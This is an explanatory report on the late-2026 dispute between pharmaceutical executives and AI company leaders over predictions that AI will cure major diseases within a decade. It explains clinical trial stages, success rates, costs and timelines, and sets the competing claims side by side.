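# Will AI cure most diseases within a decade? The dispute between drugmakers and technology leaders in November 2026

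## What is the dispute about, and how does a new medicine reach patients?

Technology leaders and drug companies disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cure most diseases within about ten years. In *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*, Shrivastav quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness will be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Drug company executives replied in November 2026 that human biology and the testing of medicines in people make this impossible. One of them, Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such projections "complete BS".

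Talk of "curing" a disease conflates finding a drug, proving that it works, and ending the disease. Most companies that find a drug fail to prove that it works, and even a drug that passes every test may only slow the disease.

"AI" also covers two kinds of software. *一家“一人药企”被Anthropic收购，AI巨头为何纷纷杀入制药业？* (刘, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes drug companies using both. Specialised models learn from data on molecules and proteins. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of proteins, and the DeepMind offshoot Isomorphic Labs designs drugs with related technology. General language models such as Anthropic's Claude work as research agents that plan experiments, analyse data and check documents. An AI-discovered drug is one whose target or molecule came largely from such software, though analysts differ on what counts.

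### From a target to the first human trial

Suppose a company wants to develop a pill for chronic kidney disease, in which the kidneys slowly scar and stop filtering the blood. It starts by choosing a target, the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that the drug is meant to act on. Here, the target is a protein that biologists suspect drives the scarring. Chemists look for a molecule that blocks it, make many variants, and keep the ones that bind firmly to the protein, don't act on other proteins, and last long enough in the blood. The molecule the company picks for development is called the drug candidate until a regulator approves it as a medicine. Drug discovery is all the work from choosing the target to having a candidate ready for safety testing.

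Only one or two of every 10,000 substances made in laboratories become marketable medicines, according to a European industry federation's figure cited in *What is the impact of patient recruitment on offshoring of clinical trials?*

The company then tests the candidate in the laboratory and in animals, a stage called preclinical testing, to learn whether it is safe enough to try in people and at what dose. How useful the results are depends on the tests' predictive validity, meaning how well a laboratory, animal or computer model ranks drugs by how they will perform in people. If a mouse's kidneys scar for different reasons from a patient's, a drug that helps the mouse may do nothing for the patient. Merck Manuals puts this early development at 2 to 6.5 years. The usual published success rates leave this stage out because they start at the first human trial.

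In the United States the company then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to begin clinical trials. The FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide to clinical research, lists what goes into the application: the animal data, information on manufacturing, the plans for the trials and any earlier results in people. FDA reviewers have 30 days to answer. They can impose a "clinical hold", which delays or stops the trial, but they rarely do.

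### Three phases of trials

Phase 1 is mainly about safety. Between 20 and 100 people, often healthy volunteers, take the kidney pill while doctors raise the dose and watch for side effects. Cancer drugs are instead tested in volunteers who have the cancer being treated. The FDA says a Phase 1 study lasts several months, while Merck Manuals allows a year and a half for the whole phase. Part of the difference is that a drug usually goes through several studies. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) counted 19,927 trials of 2,092 active ingredients at 18 large companies, an average of between nine and ten trials per ingredient.

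A stage's success rate is the share of candidates entering it that pass, and the success rate for the whole path is the share that regulators approve. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024), a white paper from the data company Citeline, has the newest full set of rates by stage. In its data, which cover 2014 to 2023, 47.3% of candidates passed Phase 1.

Phase 2 brings the first serious evidence of efficacy, meaning whether the drug improves the patient's condition. Up to several hundred people with the disease take part, for several months to two years. The researchers choose an endpoint, the result that the trial will measure. For kidney patients, the outcome that matters is kidney failure, which leads to dialysis or a transplant but can take many years to occur. A Phase 2 trial may therefore use a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in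 for the real outcome, such as the amount of protein in the urine. This saves time, but a drug may improve that measurement without delaying kidney failure. Only 28.0% of candidates pass this phase, and those that do still need further testing because, according to the FDA's guide, Phase 2 studies are too small to show whether a drug will be beneficial.

In Phase 3 the company tries to confirm the benefit on a large scale, comparing the pill with a placebo, an existing medicine or both. The FDA says these trials involve 300 to 3,000 participants and last one to four years; Merck Manuals gives an upper limit of 30,000 people and a typical length of 3.5 years. The trials have to be large partly to detect rare harms. If a side effect occurs in one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing at least one case among 100 people taking the drug is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10%. Among 3,000 people, the chance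 is about 95%. Of the candidates that reach Phase 3, 55.0% pass.

### Review, sale and afterwards

According to the FDA's guide, the standard is adequate data from two large, controlled trials before a company applies to sell its drug. Reviewers then decide whether the evidence shows that the drug works and that its benefits justify its risks. This review takes six months to a year, according to Merck Manuals. Companies enroll no new participants during the review unless the agency wants more studies, which it sometimes does. The pass rate is high, at 91.8%, because companies have already dropped most of the weak candidates.

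Biotility, at the University of Florida, notes that nobody can have complete information about a drug's safety on the day it is approved. Companies may continue to study its safety after it goes on sale, in Phase 4 trials of several thousand patients.

A drug can be approved without curing a disease. According to the FDA, Phase 3 is meant to find out whether a product offers a treatment benefit to a specific population. The kidney pill could meet that standard by delaying some patients' dialysis by a couple of years. *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026), from the IQVIA Institute, the research arm of a company that runs clinical trials, lists 79 new active substances launched worldwide in 2025, 30 of them the first in their class. Based on the drugs now in late trials and past success rates, the institute expects 70 to 80 launches a year over the next five years.

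### How the odds multiply

To get from Phase 1 to approval a candidate has to pass all four hurdles, so the overall chance is the product of the separate rates:

0.473 × 0.280 × 0.550 × 0.918 ≈ 0.067

That is 6.7%, or about one in fifteen. For 1,000 candidates that enter Phase 1, Chancellor's rates work out as follows.

| Stage | Candidates entering | Pass rate | Candidates passing | Candidates lost |
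|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 1,000 | 47.3% | 473 | 527 |
| Phase 2 | 473 | 28.0% | 132 | 341 |
| Phase 3 | 132 | 55.0% | 73 | 59 |
| Regulatory review | 73 | 91.8% | 67 | 6 |

Phase 2 is the hardest stage to pass. It stops 72% of the candidates that reach it, most often because the drug does not help patients enough. Phase 1 now removes more candidates in total because every candidate goes through it, but Phase 2 used to remove more. An analysis of 2003 to 2011, which Schuhmacher and colleagues cite, found pass rates of 64% for Phase 1 and 32% for Phase 2. At those rates, Phase 1 would remove 360 of the thousand candidates and Phase 2 would remove 435.

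Chancellor attributes the change partly to a shift in practice. Companies used to treat Phase 1 as a safety check in healthy volunteers. Now they increasingly enrol patients and look at surrogate measures of efficacy from the start, so they can drop a weak drug before paying for larger trials. A falling Phase 1 success rate is therefore not entirely a bad sign. Chancellor worries more about Phase 3, where the success rate has also slipped.

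### Why estimates of the odds differ

People in the industry usually quote a figure of one in ten. It comes from that analysis of 2003 to 2011, which found 10.4%. One in ten is still a fair round number, but published estimates range from under 7% to over 25%.

Much of the spread comes from what each analyst counts. Chancellor's 10,954 cases are pairs of a drug and a disease, so a drug that a company tries against three diseases and gets approved for one counts as one success and two failures. Schuhmacher and colleagues counted each active ingredient once, as a success if it won a first approval for any use. Their average across the 18 companies for 2006 to 2022 was 14.3%, ranging from 8.1% at AbbVie to 22.8% at Amgen. Pooling the companies gives 13.1%, or 274 approvals from 2,092 ingredients. Their method also works better than a stage-by-stage calculation when trials merge two phases or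 skip one. But it covers only large, experienced firms, and it could not correct for trials already running in 2006 or still running in 2022.

Estimated success rates also depend on the sample. Wong, Siah and Lo (2018), in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, warned that earlier estimates used fairly small samples from databases curated by the industry, and instead assembled records on more than 21,000 compounds. The highest estimate that Schuhmacher and colleagues discuss, 26.1%, covers cancer products from the 20 biggest companies between 1990 and 2005, and later analyses did not confirm it. Chancellor's figure for cancer is 4.7%, based on all companies in a later decade.

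A drug's chance of approval from Phase 1 varies about fourfold by disease, from 4.5% for respiratory drugs to 19.1% for blood disorder drugs. The imaginary kidney pill would be close to average, at 6.4%. Drugs for most of the diseases that Amodei named have below-average chances: 4.7% for cancer, 5.3% for neurology (which includes Alzheimer's) and 6.0% for cardiovascular disease. Psychiatry is above average, at 8.8%.

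The success rate reported in successive editions of the Citeline series fell from 10.4% to 9.6%, 7.9% and finally 6.7%. Chancellor suggests that companies have already picked the easier targets, and that cancer, a crowded field with a low success rate, has taken a growing share of the work. Some failures are also business decisions to drop drugs with poor sales prospects, which better science would not rescue. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) reviewed six decades of published figures in *Need for NAMs* and found that between 80% and 91% of candidates entering Phase 1 have failed since the 1960s. Several of these researchers campaign against animal testing, but the failure rates come from other people's studies and agree with the other estimates. The decline seems to have paused lately. Roland (2026) reports in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*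 that industry-wide success rates were unchanged from the year before.

### What it costs and how long it takes

Failure is most expensive in Phase 3, because by then the company has paid for every earlier stage as well as a trial with hundreds or thousands of patients. At a success rate of 6.7%, revenue from each approved drug also has to cover the cost of about fourteen others that were tested in people and failed. Filipova and colleagues estimate that roughly 75% of research and development spending goes on failures.

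Estimates of the cost of a new drug vary widely because some count only what a company spent on the successful drug, which gives a much lower figure than including the failures and the cost of tying up money for years. The consultancy Deloitte, whose figures 刘 reports, put the average for 20 large companies at $2.67 billion in 2025, up from $2.23 billion the year before. Schuhmacher and colleagues cite $6.1 billion of research spending for each new drug. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives an average of $704 million from the literature, with a range from $318 million to $2.8 billion.

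Estimates of time agree better. The stages in Merck Manuals add up to between 9.5 and 14.5 years: 2 to 6.5 years before human trials, 7 years in them and 0.5 to 1 year of review. Schuhmacher and colleagues give an average of 14 years from first idea to launch, including 8 to 10 years between the first human trial and approval.

Clinical development has recently been taking longer. According to IQVIA (2026), the median time reached 10 years in 2025, which Roland notes equals the longest of the past decade. That time includes recruiting patients and the gaps between trials, which grew by three months. Companies need those gaps to analyse results, raise money and plan the next study, but adding up typical phase lengths leaves them out.

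Human testing is therefore the slowest necessary step, and it limits how much time can be saved by speeding up the others. Even if discovery and preclinical work took no time, the 8 to 10 years of clinical testing would remain. At the 2025 median pace, a candidate that enters its first human trial in December 2026 would reach approval around the end of 2036. Unless trials become much shorter, most of the medicines that could make Amodei's prediction come true would have to be in human testing already.

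## What did each side say, and when?

Leiden made his "complete BS" remark before Amodei's "relics of the past" prediction. The Wall Street Journal had published Leiden's remark by 5 November 2026, and Amodei's sentence comes from a video released on 10 November. Shrivastav presents the two in the opposite order, and Leiden's remark looks like a reply to Amodei's, but Leiden was answering earlier claims with different wording.

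### Promises before November

Leaders of AI companies had been talking about cures for at least a year. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that with enough computing power AI could "maybe" work out how to cure cancer, according to an August 2026 article in Transformer, a publication about AI. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, went further, estimating in 2025 that AI might solve all human diseases within a decade, according to קאהאן (2026) in *מנכ"ל ענקית התרופות מצנן את ההתלהבות*, an article for the Israeli news site ynet.

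Hassabis has also said that AI could speed up work on new drugs, but reporters disagree about which stages he meant. Ramesh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years*, reports that Hassabis said in a talk at the Indian Institute of Science that a new drug takes about ten years to develop and that AI might reduce this to months or even weeks. According to Shrivastav, he was talking about reducing drug discovery to weeks, a stage that ends before the first human trial. Hassabis acknowledged in the talk that predicting the shapes of proteins is only one part of making a medicine, and that researchers must still show a compound works and has no harmful side effects.

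By August 2026, Amodei had written in a post quoted by Transformer that "saying that AI will cure cancer is more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that most people think it deceptive. He thought the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. He argued that only an actual cure would persuade anyone, but he did not withdraw the prediction. Scientists were already objecting in public that summer. The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets* opens with Eric Topol, a cardiologist known for his research on AI in healthcare, who calls himself a great admirer of Hassabis.

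On 23 September, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reported a new prediction by Amodei that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years. Claude had just discovered a molecular machine that may be a new mechanism for editing genes. *Vertex执行董事长称AI在5至10年内治愈大多数人类疾病是胡说* (金融界, 2026), a machine-written Chinese summary of the later dispute, reports that Amodei calls such cures possible, which is weaker than calling them likely.

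On 27 October, Anthropic described its medical work. Ramesh reports that the company had research partnerships with six organisations developing medicines and had begun its own drug discovery programmes, some for rare childhood diseases such as forms of muscular dystrophy. Anthropic acknowledged that most of this work was still preclinical.

### The Journal's report

金融界 posted its summary of the Wall Street Journal's report at 10:33 a.m. on 5 November, Beijing time. The Journal had therefore published by the evening of 4 November, New York time, almost a week before Amodei's video.

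The report contrasted the views of three drug company leaders with those of the technology industry. Leiden is executive chairman of Vertex, a Boston company best known for its cystic fibrosis drugs. He said that about 50 AI companies had worked through a set of 10,000 Vertex compounds and none had produced a working drug. According to 金融界, he complained that AI does not work on its own and that, in Vertex's experience, the companies that say it does had not lived up to that claim.

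Accounts differ on what Leiden called "complete BS". According to Ramesh, it was the claim that AI could cure 90% of human diseases within seven years. 金融界 presents the remark as a response to Amodei's September statement. 东方财富网's *龙头药企高管集体为“AI治愈疾病”叙事降温* (2026), another Chinese summary from 5 November, also reports that Leiden rejected a 90% figure, though it doesn't mention seven years. Ramesh's version is therefore more likely. None of the three accounts names anyone who had made the 90% claim. It resembles Amodei's claim but is stronger, because 90% is much more than "most" and seven years is in the first half of his five-to-ten-year range.

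The other two executives were milder. Pascal Soriot, chief executive of AstraZeneca, said that diseases and biology are complicated and that it may be premature to say AI will cure cancer. George Yancopoulos, president and chief scientific officer of the American company Regeneron, said that AI would not miraculously tell researchers what to do, and would not cut drug development from 15 years to five. Leiden was talking about whether AI finds drugs, Yancopoulos about how long drugs take to develop, and Soriot only about whether anyone can yet justify the claim.

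### The video of 10 November

Anthropic included a 42-minute video in its roadshow, the series of presentations that a company gives to investors before it sells shares. In the video, Amodei said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade". He also said that "if we do this right" people could create "an age of miracles". In the published quotations, he applied that condition to the age of miracles but not to his prediction about the four diseases, which he qualified only with "I think".

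Many people saw the sentence in an altered form. Marcus (2026), in *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, reproduces a post on X with a caption that Anthropic's chief executive predicts these diseases "will be cured in less than 10 years". The post had 2.45 million views when Marcus copied it. The caption replaced "relics of the past" with "cured", and several of the best-known replies responded to the caption.

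Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, had just published an essay on why he would not buy Anthropic's shares, and he compared Amodei to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder of the fraudulent blood-testing company Theranos. His selection of replies is one-sided, and their number doesn't measure expert opinion. But he reproduces the posts with their dates and original wording, which makes his article a better record of the exchange than most news reports.

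Topol replied to the captioned post less than five hours after it appeared. He wrote that he wished the prediction would come true, but that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible". He added that he was very optimistic about what AI would do for health.

Dave Ricks, chairman and chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly, replied on 11 November to the journalist Meg Tirrell, who had quoted Amodei's sentence and asked people in biology what they thought of it. Ricks wrote that the outcome Amodei described would be amazing but was "not likely". His reasons were that most of biology remains unmapped and that "randomized human proof is the long pole in the tent", meaning that trials in which chance decides who gets the drug take longer than anything else. He was excited about AI in his industry but expected "steady and incremental" progress.

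Ricks had held much the same view before the video. In an interview that Fortune (2026) reported in March, he said that most large language models fail to master the nuance of biology, because biology does not follow rules the way human language does. He said of human knowledge in general, "We're sort of like a toddler in the language of biology". He put his hopes in many specialised models, each trained for a narrow prediction problem, like AlphaFold.

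Some of the lesser-known people Marcus quotes were more specific. Rich Law wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology and that a drug needs five to eight years of clinical testing, though he thought AI would probably yield a few better drugs slightly faster. Rod Wong, a doctor who called himself an "AI bull", expected drug development to become much shorter but listed steps that nobody can skip, including mouse experiments, manufacturing and dealings with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer medicine company, thought a more realistic goal was to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they now do with HIV.

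### A reply from Anthropic's own board

Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the Swiss drugmaker Novartis, gave the most awkward reply for Amodei, because Narasimhan also sits on Anthropic's board. In a Financial Times interview, which קאהאן described on 24 November, he rejected forecasts that AI would cure diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's within five to ten years. He said the technology industry approaches medicine as an engineer would and overlooks how complicated the body is.

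Narasimhan said people understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body but a far larger share of how computer code and language work, so AI models learn and predict much better in those fields. The 5% conveys how little is known, since nobody has a count of everything that happens in a body. Law's "less than 1%" concerns available data, so the two figures do not conflict. Narasimhan nonetheless expects that within a decade AI will take several years off the development of an average drug, and Novartis uses it throughout its research.

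קאהאן also reports a speech that Amodei gave on 19 November to mark Anthropic's stock market debut. Amodei said that progress in curing diseases is too slow, and that sufficiently powerful AI working with people could compress a hundred years of scientific and medical progress into ten. This is more guarded than the video, because he said "could", gave people a share of the work, and described the pace of research without setting a date for the end of any disease.

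### The Journal's second article, and Pfizer

On 30 November, the Hindustan Times reprinted a separate Wall Street Journal article, *Biology Is Outsmarting Investors Betting Billions on AI Drugs* (2026). It focuses on the people paying for the research rather than on executives' forecasts, and Hassabis is pictured as the head of Isomorphic Labs. The article says the technology industry's recent history has encouraged optimism that problems which now seem intractable will become solvable as models grow more powerful. Narasimhan's remark about code and language is an objection to that inference: success in fields that people understand well may not carry over to one that they understand poorly.

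The argument continued in December. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review article that judged Amodei's timetable impossible because human testing takes years. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, told the magazine that his company already uses AI "for everything", including drafting documents and summarising thousands of safety reports from 140 countries. Pfizer wants to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials. Boshoff said that AI is helping gradually, but that "this isn't solved in a day by AI".

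### Are AI researchers taking up smoking?

One anecdote about the optimists spread widely that autumn. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data-analysis company Palantir, told it on the CBS programme "Face the Nation" on 11 October (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026). Gruber (2026) quotes the passage in *Shyam Sankar, CTO of Palantir, Says AI Researchers Have Started Smoking*. Sankar said that "so many AI researchers have started smoking" to signal to one another how much they believe in AI. The presenter, Margaret Brennan, interrupted to say that this made no sense. Sankar said their reasoning was that someone certain that AI will cure cancer can smoke without worrying, and that doing so shows "my chips are all in".

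Sankar was mocking the belief. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Palantir's CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* that he presented the researchers' smoking as a sign of "mass psychosis" in Silicon Valley but cited no evidence that they smoke. He named no researchers or companies. Gruber, a writer who openly dislikes Anthropic, guessed that Sankar must have meant people there. It is also unconfirmed whether the Journal was referring to Sankar in its November report. The summaries by Ramesh, 东方财富网 and 金融界 mention neither him nor smoking.

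The nearest thing to evidence concerns startup founders rather than researchers. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a September Business Insider article, which reported that some founders had taken up cigarettes, partly because smoking helped them to network. One of them, Avi Schiffmann, whose company Friend makes a wearable AI device, joked that by the time anyone gets lung cancer "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that". This doesn't show that researchers smoke to prove their faith, let alone that many do. TechSpot's *Some AI researchers are taking up smoking* (2026) states the claim as fact in its headline but adds "assuming this is true" in the text.

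### Where the speakers contradict each other

The statements differ in which diseases they cover, what is supposed to happen to those diseases, and how confident the speaker is.

| Speaker | When | Diseases | Outcome | Time allowed | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | 2025 | All | Solved | A decade | It might happen |
| Amodei | September 2026 | Most | Cured | 5 to 10 years | It is possible |
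| Claim that Leiden rejected | By 5 November | 90% | Cured | 7 years | It could happen |
| Soriot | By 5 November | Cancer | Cured | None given | Perhaps premature to say |
| Amodei | 10 November | Cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease, mental illness | "Relics of the past" | Under 10 years | It will happen, "I think" |
| Topol | 10 November | The same four | All cured | 10 years | Impossible |
| Ricks | 11 November | The same four | "Relics of the past" | Under 10 years | "Not likely" |
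| Narasimhan | By 24 November | Such diseases as cancer and Alzheimer's | Cured | 5 to 10 years | Rejects the forecast |

Amodei said in September that this could happen, which is compatible with Ricks's reply, because an event with a 10% chance is possible but unlikely. In November he said he thought it would happen, and that forecast, worded as "will be", cannot be right if Ricks is.

Topol's "impossible" is the strongest denial, but it is easier to defend than it sounds because he denied that medicine would cure *all* these diseases. He is right if even one of Amodei's four groups of illness remains. If each group had an even chance of disappearing by 2036, which is far more than the sceptics would grant, and the chances were independent, the probability of all four disappearing would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. The chances are not really independent, since a single advance in AI might help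 with all four groups. In the extreme case, where either all four disappeared or none did, the probability would be 50%. Amodei's prediction depends on something close to that extreme, a general leap in understanding disease that leads to cures for all four groups.

Curing "most diseases" is also different from curing the four common groups of disease that Amodei named in November. A count of individual diseases includes thousands of rare genetic disorders, some of which have a single known cause. Researchers could in principle cure most diseases on that count while leaving cancer and Alzheimer's largely as they are, or cure the four common groups while leaving most other diseases uncured. The 90% figure is ambiguous in the same way, because it could refer to diseases or to patients.

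Some of the apparent disagreement is about what counts as success. Kirchuk hopes patients with advanced cancer will live with the disease instead of dying of it, which would be a major advance for them but not a cure. Making diseases "relics of the past" would take more than cures, because even a medicine that heals everyone who takes it doesn't eliminate a disease until it reaches nearly all patients or something prevents new cases. Shrivastav lists Elon Musk's prediction among the optimistic forecasts, but it is about access and does not mention cures. Musk suggested that everyone might eventually get medical treatment as good as the president of the United States receives.

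Leiden and Amodei disagree less than their language suggests. Leiden denied that AI finds working drugs by itself, and Amodei's speech of 19 November was about AI working with people. Whether Yancopoulos contradicts Hassabis depends on which report of the Indian talk is accurate. If Hassabis meant that discovery could take weeks, both men may be right, because human trials would still take years. If he meant the whole path to an approved medicine, they cannot both be right. Yancopoulos does not quite rule out Amodei's timetable. He denied that AI would shorten the path from 15 years to five, but a nine-year path that began now would end just inside Amodei's decade.

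No such reading makes the November video consistent with the views of Ricks, Topol and Narasimhan. All three expect AI to improve medicine, but they disagree with Amodei about how fast. A century of progress in ten years means research moving ten times as fast as it otherwise would. Ricks expects steady, incremental progress, limited by how little people know about biology and how long it takes to show that a drug works in patients.

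## Why do technology leaders expect cures within a decade?

The fullest argument for cures within a decade is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay Amodei published in October 2024, two years before drug company executives dismissed the idea in the Wall Street Journal. He predicts that AI could give biology and medicine the next 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He presents this as what might happen "if everything goes right" and warns that he could easily be wrong.

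The 5 to 10 years start only when "powerful AI" exists, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026 or much later. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing experiments. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

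In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was at least 95% sure such AI would exist within ten years, with about even odds that it would arrive in one to three. If it arrives between early 2027 and early 2029, the 5 to 10 years in his argument would end between 2032 and 2039. The "less than a decade" in his November 2026 video ends in late 2036, so it covers only part of that range.

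### AI as a researcher

Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, tells people or laboratory robots how to run them, and invents new ways to measure things. The head of a university laboratory already works much like this, deciding what graduate students should do at the bench. Many biologists doubt that AI can transform their field, because software that analyses data cannot improve the data. Amodei thinks they have the wrong kind of AI in mind, since a virtual biologist could speed up every step of research that depends on thinking, not just data analysis.

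Amodei then estimates that scientists make only about one major discovery in biology a year, and that these discoveries arguably account for more than half of all progress in the field. Most are methods for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, a technique for editing genes; cheap genome sequencing; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells, reprogram them to attack cancer and put them back. One such method can lead to treatments for many diseases, so AI would not need a separate breakthrough for each.

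Amodei thinks these discoveries could come at least ten times as often with many more talented researchers. He notes that the same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many successful projects had little money or support. Many of the discoveries are also independent of one another, so different teams could pursue them at the same time. Some came long after they became possible. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. In a 2026 interview, transcribed in Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*, Amodei said the idea came from someone who happened to attend a lecture on bacterial immunity and connected it with gene therapy.

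The CRISPR story shows that a valuable connection can go unnoticed for decades, but it is weak evidence of how many more remain to be found. Amodei believes there are hundreds. People remember the neglected ideas that worked and forget most of those that didn't, which makes good ideas look easier to spot than they were. Amodei himself calls the factor of ten a guess.

### A century of progress in a decade

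At ten times the usual rate, 5 to 10 years of research would produce 50 to 100 years of progress. Amodei doubts that AI could fit a century of progress into a single year, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones and many experiments take a fixed time. Millions of copies of an AI could run thousands of projects at once, but they would still have to wait for cells to grow in each one.

He has a personal reason to care whether cures arrive a few years sooner. Fortune (2025) reports that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% three or four years later.

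In the essay, his forecasts for the four groups of illness he named in the November video were more modest than "relics of the past".

| Illness | What Amodei expected in the essay | What he thought might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | Deaths and new cases could fall by 95% or more | Some rare, difficult cancers |
| Alzheimer's | Prevention | Damage in people who already have the disease |
| Heart disease | Better treatment | He names no exceptions |
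| Mental illness | Cures or very effective treatment for most of it | Perhaps conditions rooted in the brain's structure |

Amodei bases his cancer forecast partly on the death rate, which has fallen by about 2% a year for several decades. If that continued for a century, about 13% of today's rate (0.98¹⁰⁰) would remain, which supports his claim that medicine is on course to eliminate most cancer deaths. But the 95% fall he forecasts would take about 148 years at that pace. Compressing a full century of progress into a decade would therefore not be enough unless progress also beat the trend.

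### The limits Amodei concedes

Amodei argues that even superhuman intelligence would not solve everything almost at once. Animal experiments can take months, and studies in people can take years or decades. He concedes that a cancer cure may take a minimum time to develop, which more intelligence cannot shorten. Biological data are plentiful but often poor. When he measured proteins as a researcher, the results did not show which type of cell a protein came from or where in the cell it had been. Some systems are too complex to predict, and laws and institutions change slowly.

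He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace animal experiments. These advances would help meet a ten-year deadline only if they came early in the decade.

Transformer raises a problem with the data such AI would need. "Cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, and measuring what is inside a tumour cell kills it, so researchers cannot watch the same cell change. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, adds that robots still struggle with laboratory work because it requires many small decisions based on faint signals. Until robots improve, the virtual biologists would depend on people to do that work. A million new biologists would also soon run out of laboratories, a limit Amodei compares to an air force hiring more pilots when it is out of planes.

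### Would strong drugs pass trials faster?

Human trials are the most serious obstacle to Amodei's timetable, since clinical testing now takes 8 to 10 years. He blames bureaucracy for some of the delay but argues that much of it comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has significant side effects. Researchers need a very large trial to distinguish such a small benefit from chance, and regulators must then decide whether it justifies the harm. Amodei expects AI to produce drugs effective enough to make both steps easier.

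The statistics support his claim about the size of trials. By a common rule of thumb, a trial that compares two groups needs about 16/d² patients in each, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' results vary. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs about 25. But a trial of 50 patients is far too small to reveal a rare side effect, and a smaller trial doesn't shorten the time each patient must be followed.

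Amodei's example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which regulators approved in nine months. He thinks two months would have been enough. The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine is a good test of his argument because its effect was so strong that 170 cases of COVID-19 in the main trial were enough to show that it worked. Of those cases, 162 were in the placebo group and 8 were in a vaccinated group of about the same size, a reduction of 95%.

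The trial still enrolled more than 43,000 people, because even in a pandemic only a small share would fall ill within a few months. Governments also saved time by ordering doses in advance, and the companies did so by overlapping stages that normally follow one another. The nine months ended with an emergency authorisation, and full approval in the United States came only in August 2021. Amodei told Patel that it took a year and a half to get the vaccine out to everyone.

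The vaccine supports Amodei's reply for treatments whose benefit shows quickly, perhaps including a drug that shrinks most patients' tumours within weeks. But for Alzheimer's, he forecasts prevention. To prove that a drug prevents the disease, researchers would have to treat healthy people and wait for people in the comparison group to develop it, which could take many years however well the drug worked. A surrogate endpoint could shorten the wait, but only once researchers had shown it to be reliable.

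Trials can be slow even when a drug is likely to work, as they are for osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, points out that experiments on rats predict the effects of osteoporosis drugs unusually well, so 83.7% of Phase 3 trials succeed, against an average of about 58%. Yet these trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because broken bones are infrequent and researchers have to wait for enough of them. Each trial costs $500 million to $1 billion, and only two candidate drugs remain in late-stage development.

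Teslo's example shows that a trial can be slow even when the drug is likely to succeed. It is a weaker objection to Amodei's reply, which is about drugs with very large effects. If a drug prevented nearly every fracture, researchers could be sure it worked after far fewer fractures in the comparison group. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but does not think this solves the general problem.

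Teslo also quotes Amodei as telling Patel that trials will take one year. In the published transcript, Patel supposes a year, and Amodei says only that trials will go much faster than usual, "but not infinitely fast". Amodei's essay does allow about a year for a drug from start to finish.

### Hassabis's route through models of cells

Hassabis hopes to replace many slow experiments with ones run on a computer. He describes the plan in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), a conversation with a Google colleague. The plan builds on AlphaFold's success in predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An average protein could fold in roughly 10³⁰⁰ ways, far too many to try one by one. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had worked out over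 decades, and predicted the shapes of some 200 million proteins.

The next version, AlphaFold 3, predicts how proteins and other molecules interact in pairs. Hassabis wants to model a pathway next, in which many molecules affect one another in sequence, then a simple cell such as yeast, and eventually a whole organism. With a realistic enough virtual cell, researchers could explore ideas perhaps orders of magnitude faster than in the laboratory, which they would use only to confirm the results.

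His plan gives AI a smaller role than Amodei's does. Hassabis expects that for the next decade or so, human experts will supply the hypotheses and AI will make them perhaps 10 or 100 times more efficient. But his plan depends more heavily on data. Hassabis looks for three things in a scientific problem for AI: a huge number of possible answers, enough data or a simulator to learn from, and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all three. A cell also presents a huge number of possibilities, but Transformer points out that nobody has a collection of cancer data comparable to the protein structures that AlphaFold learned from. In *Tech giants see a cure for cancer in AI* (Angelo, 2026), Lilly's chief executive, Dave Ricks, estimated that predicting a protein's structure accounts for perhaps one thousandth of the kinds of problems in drug discovery.

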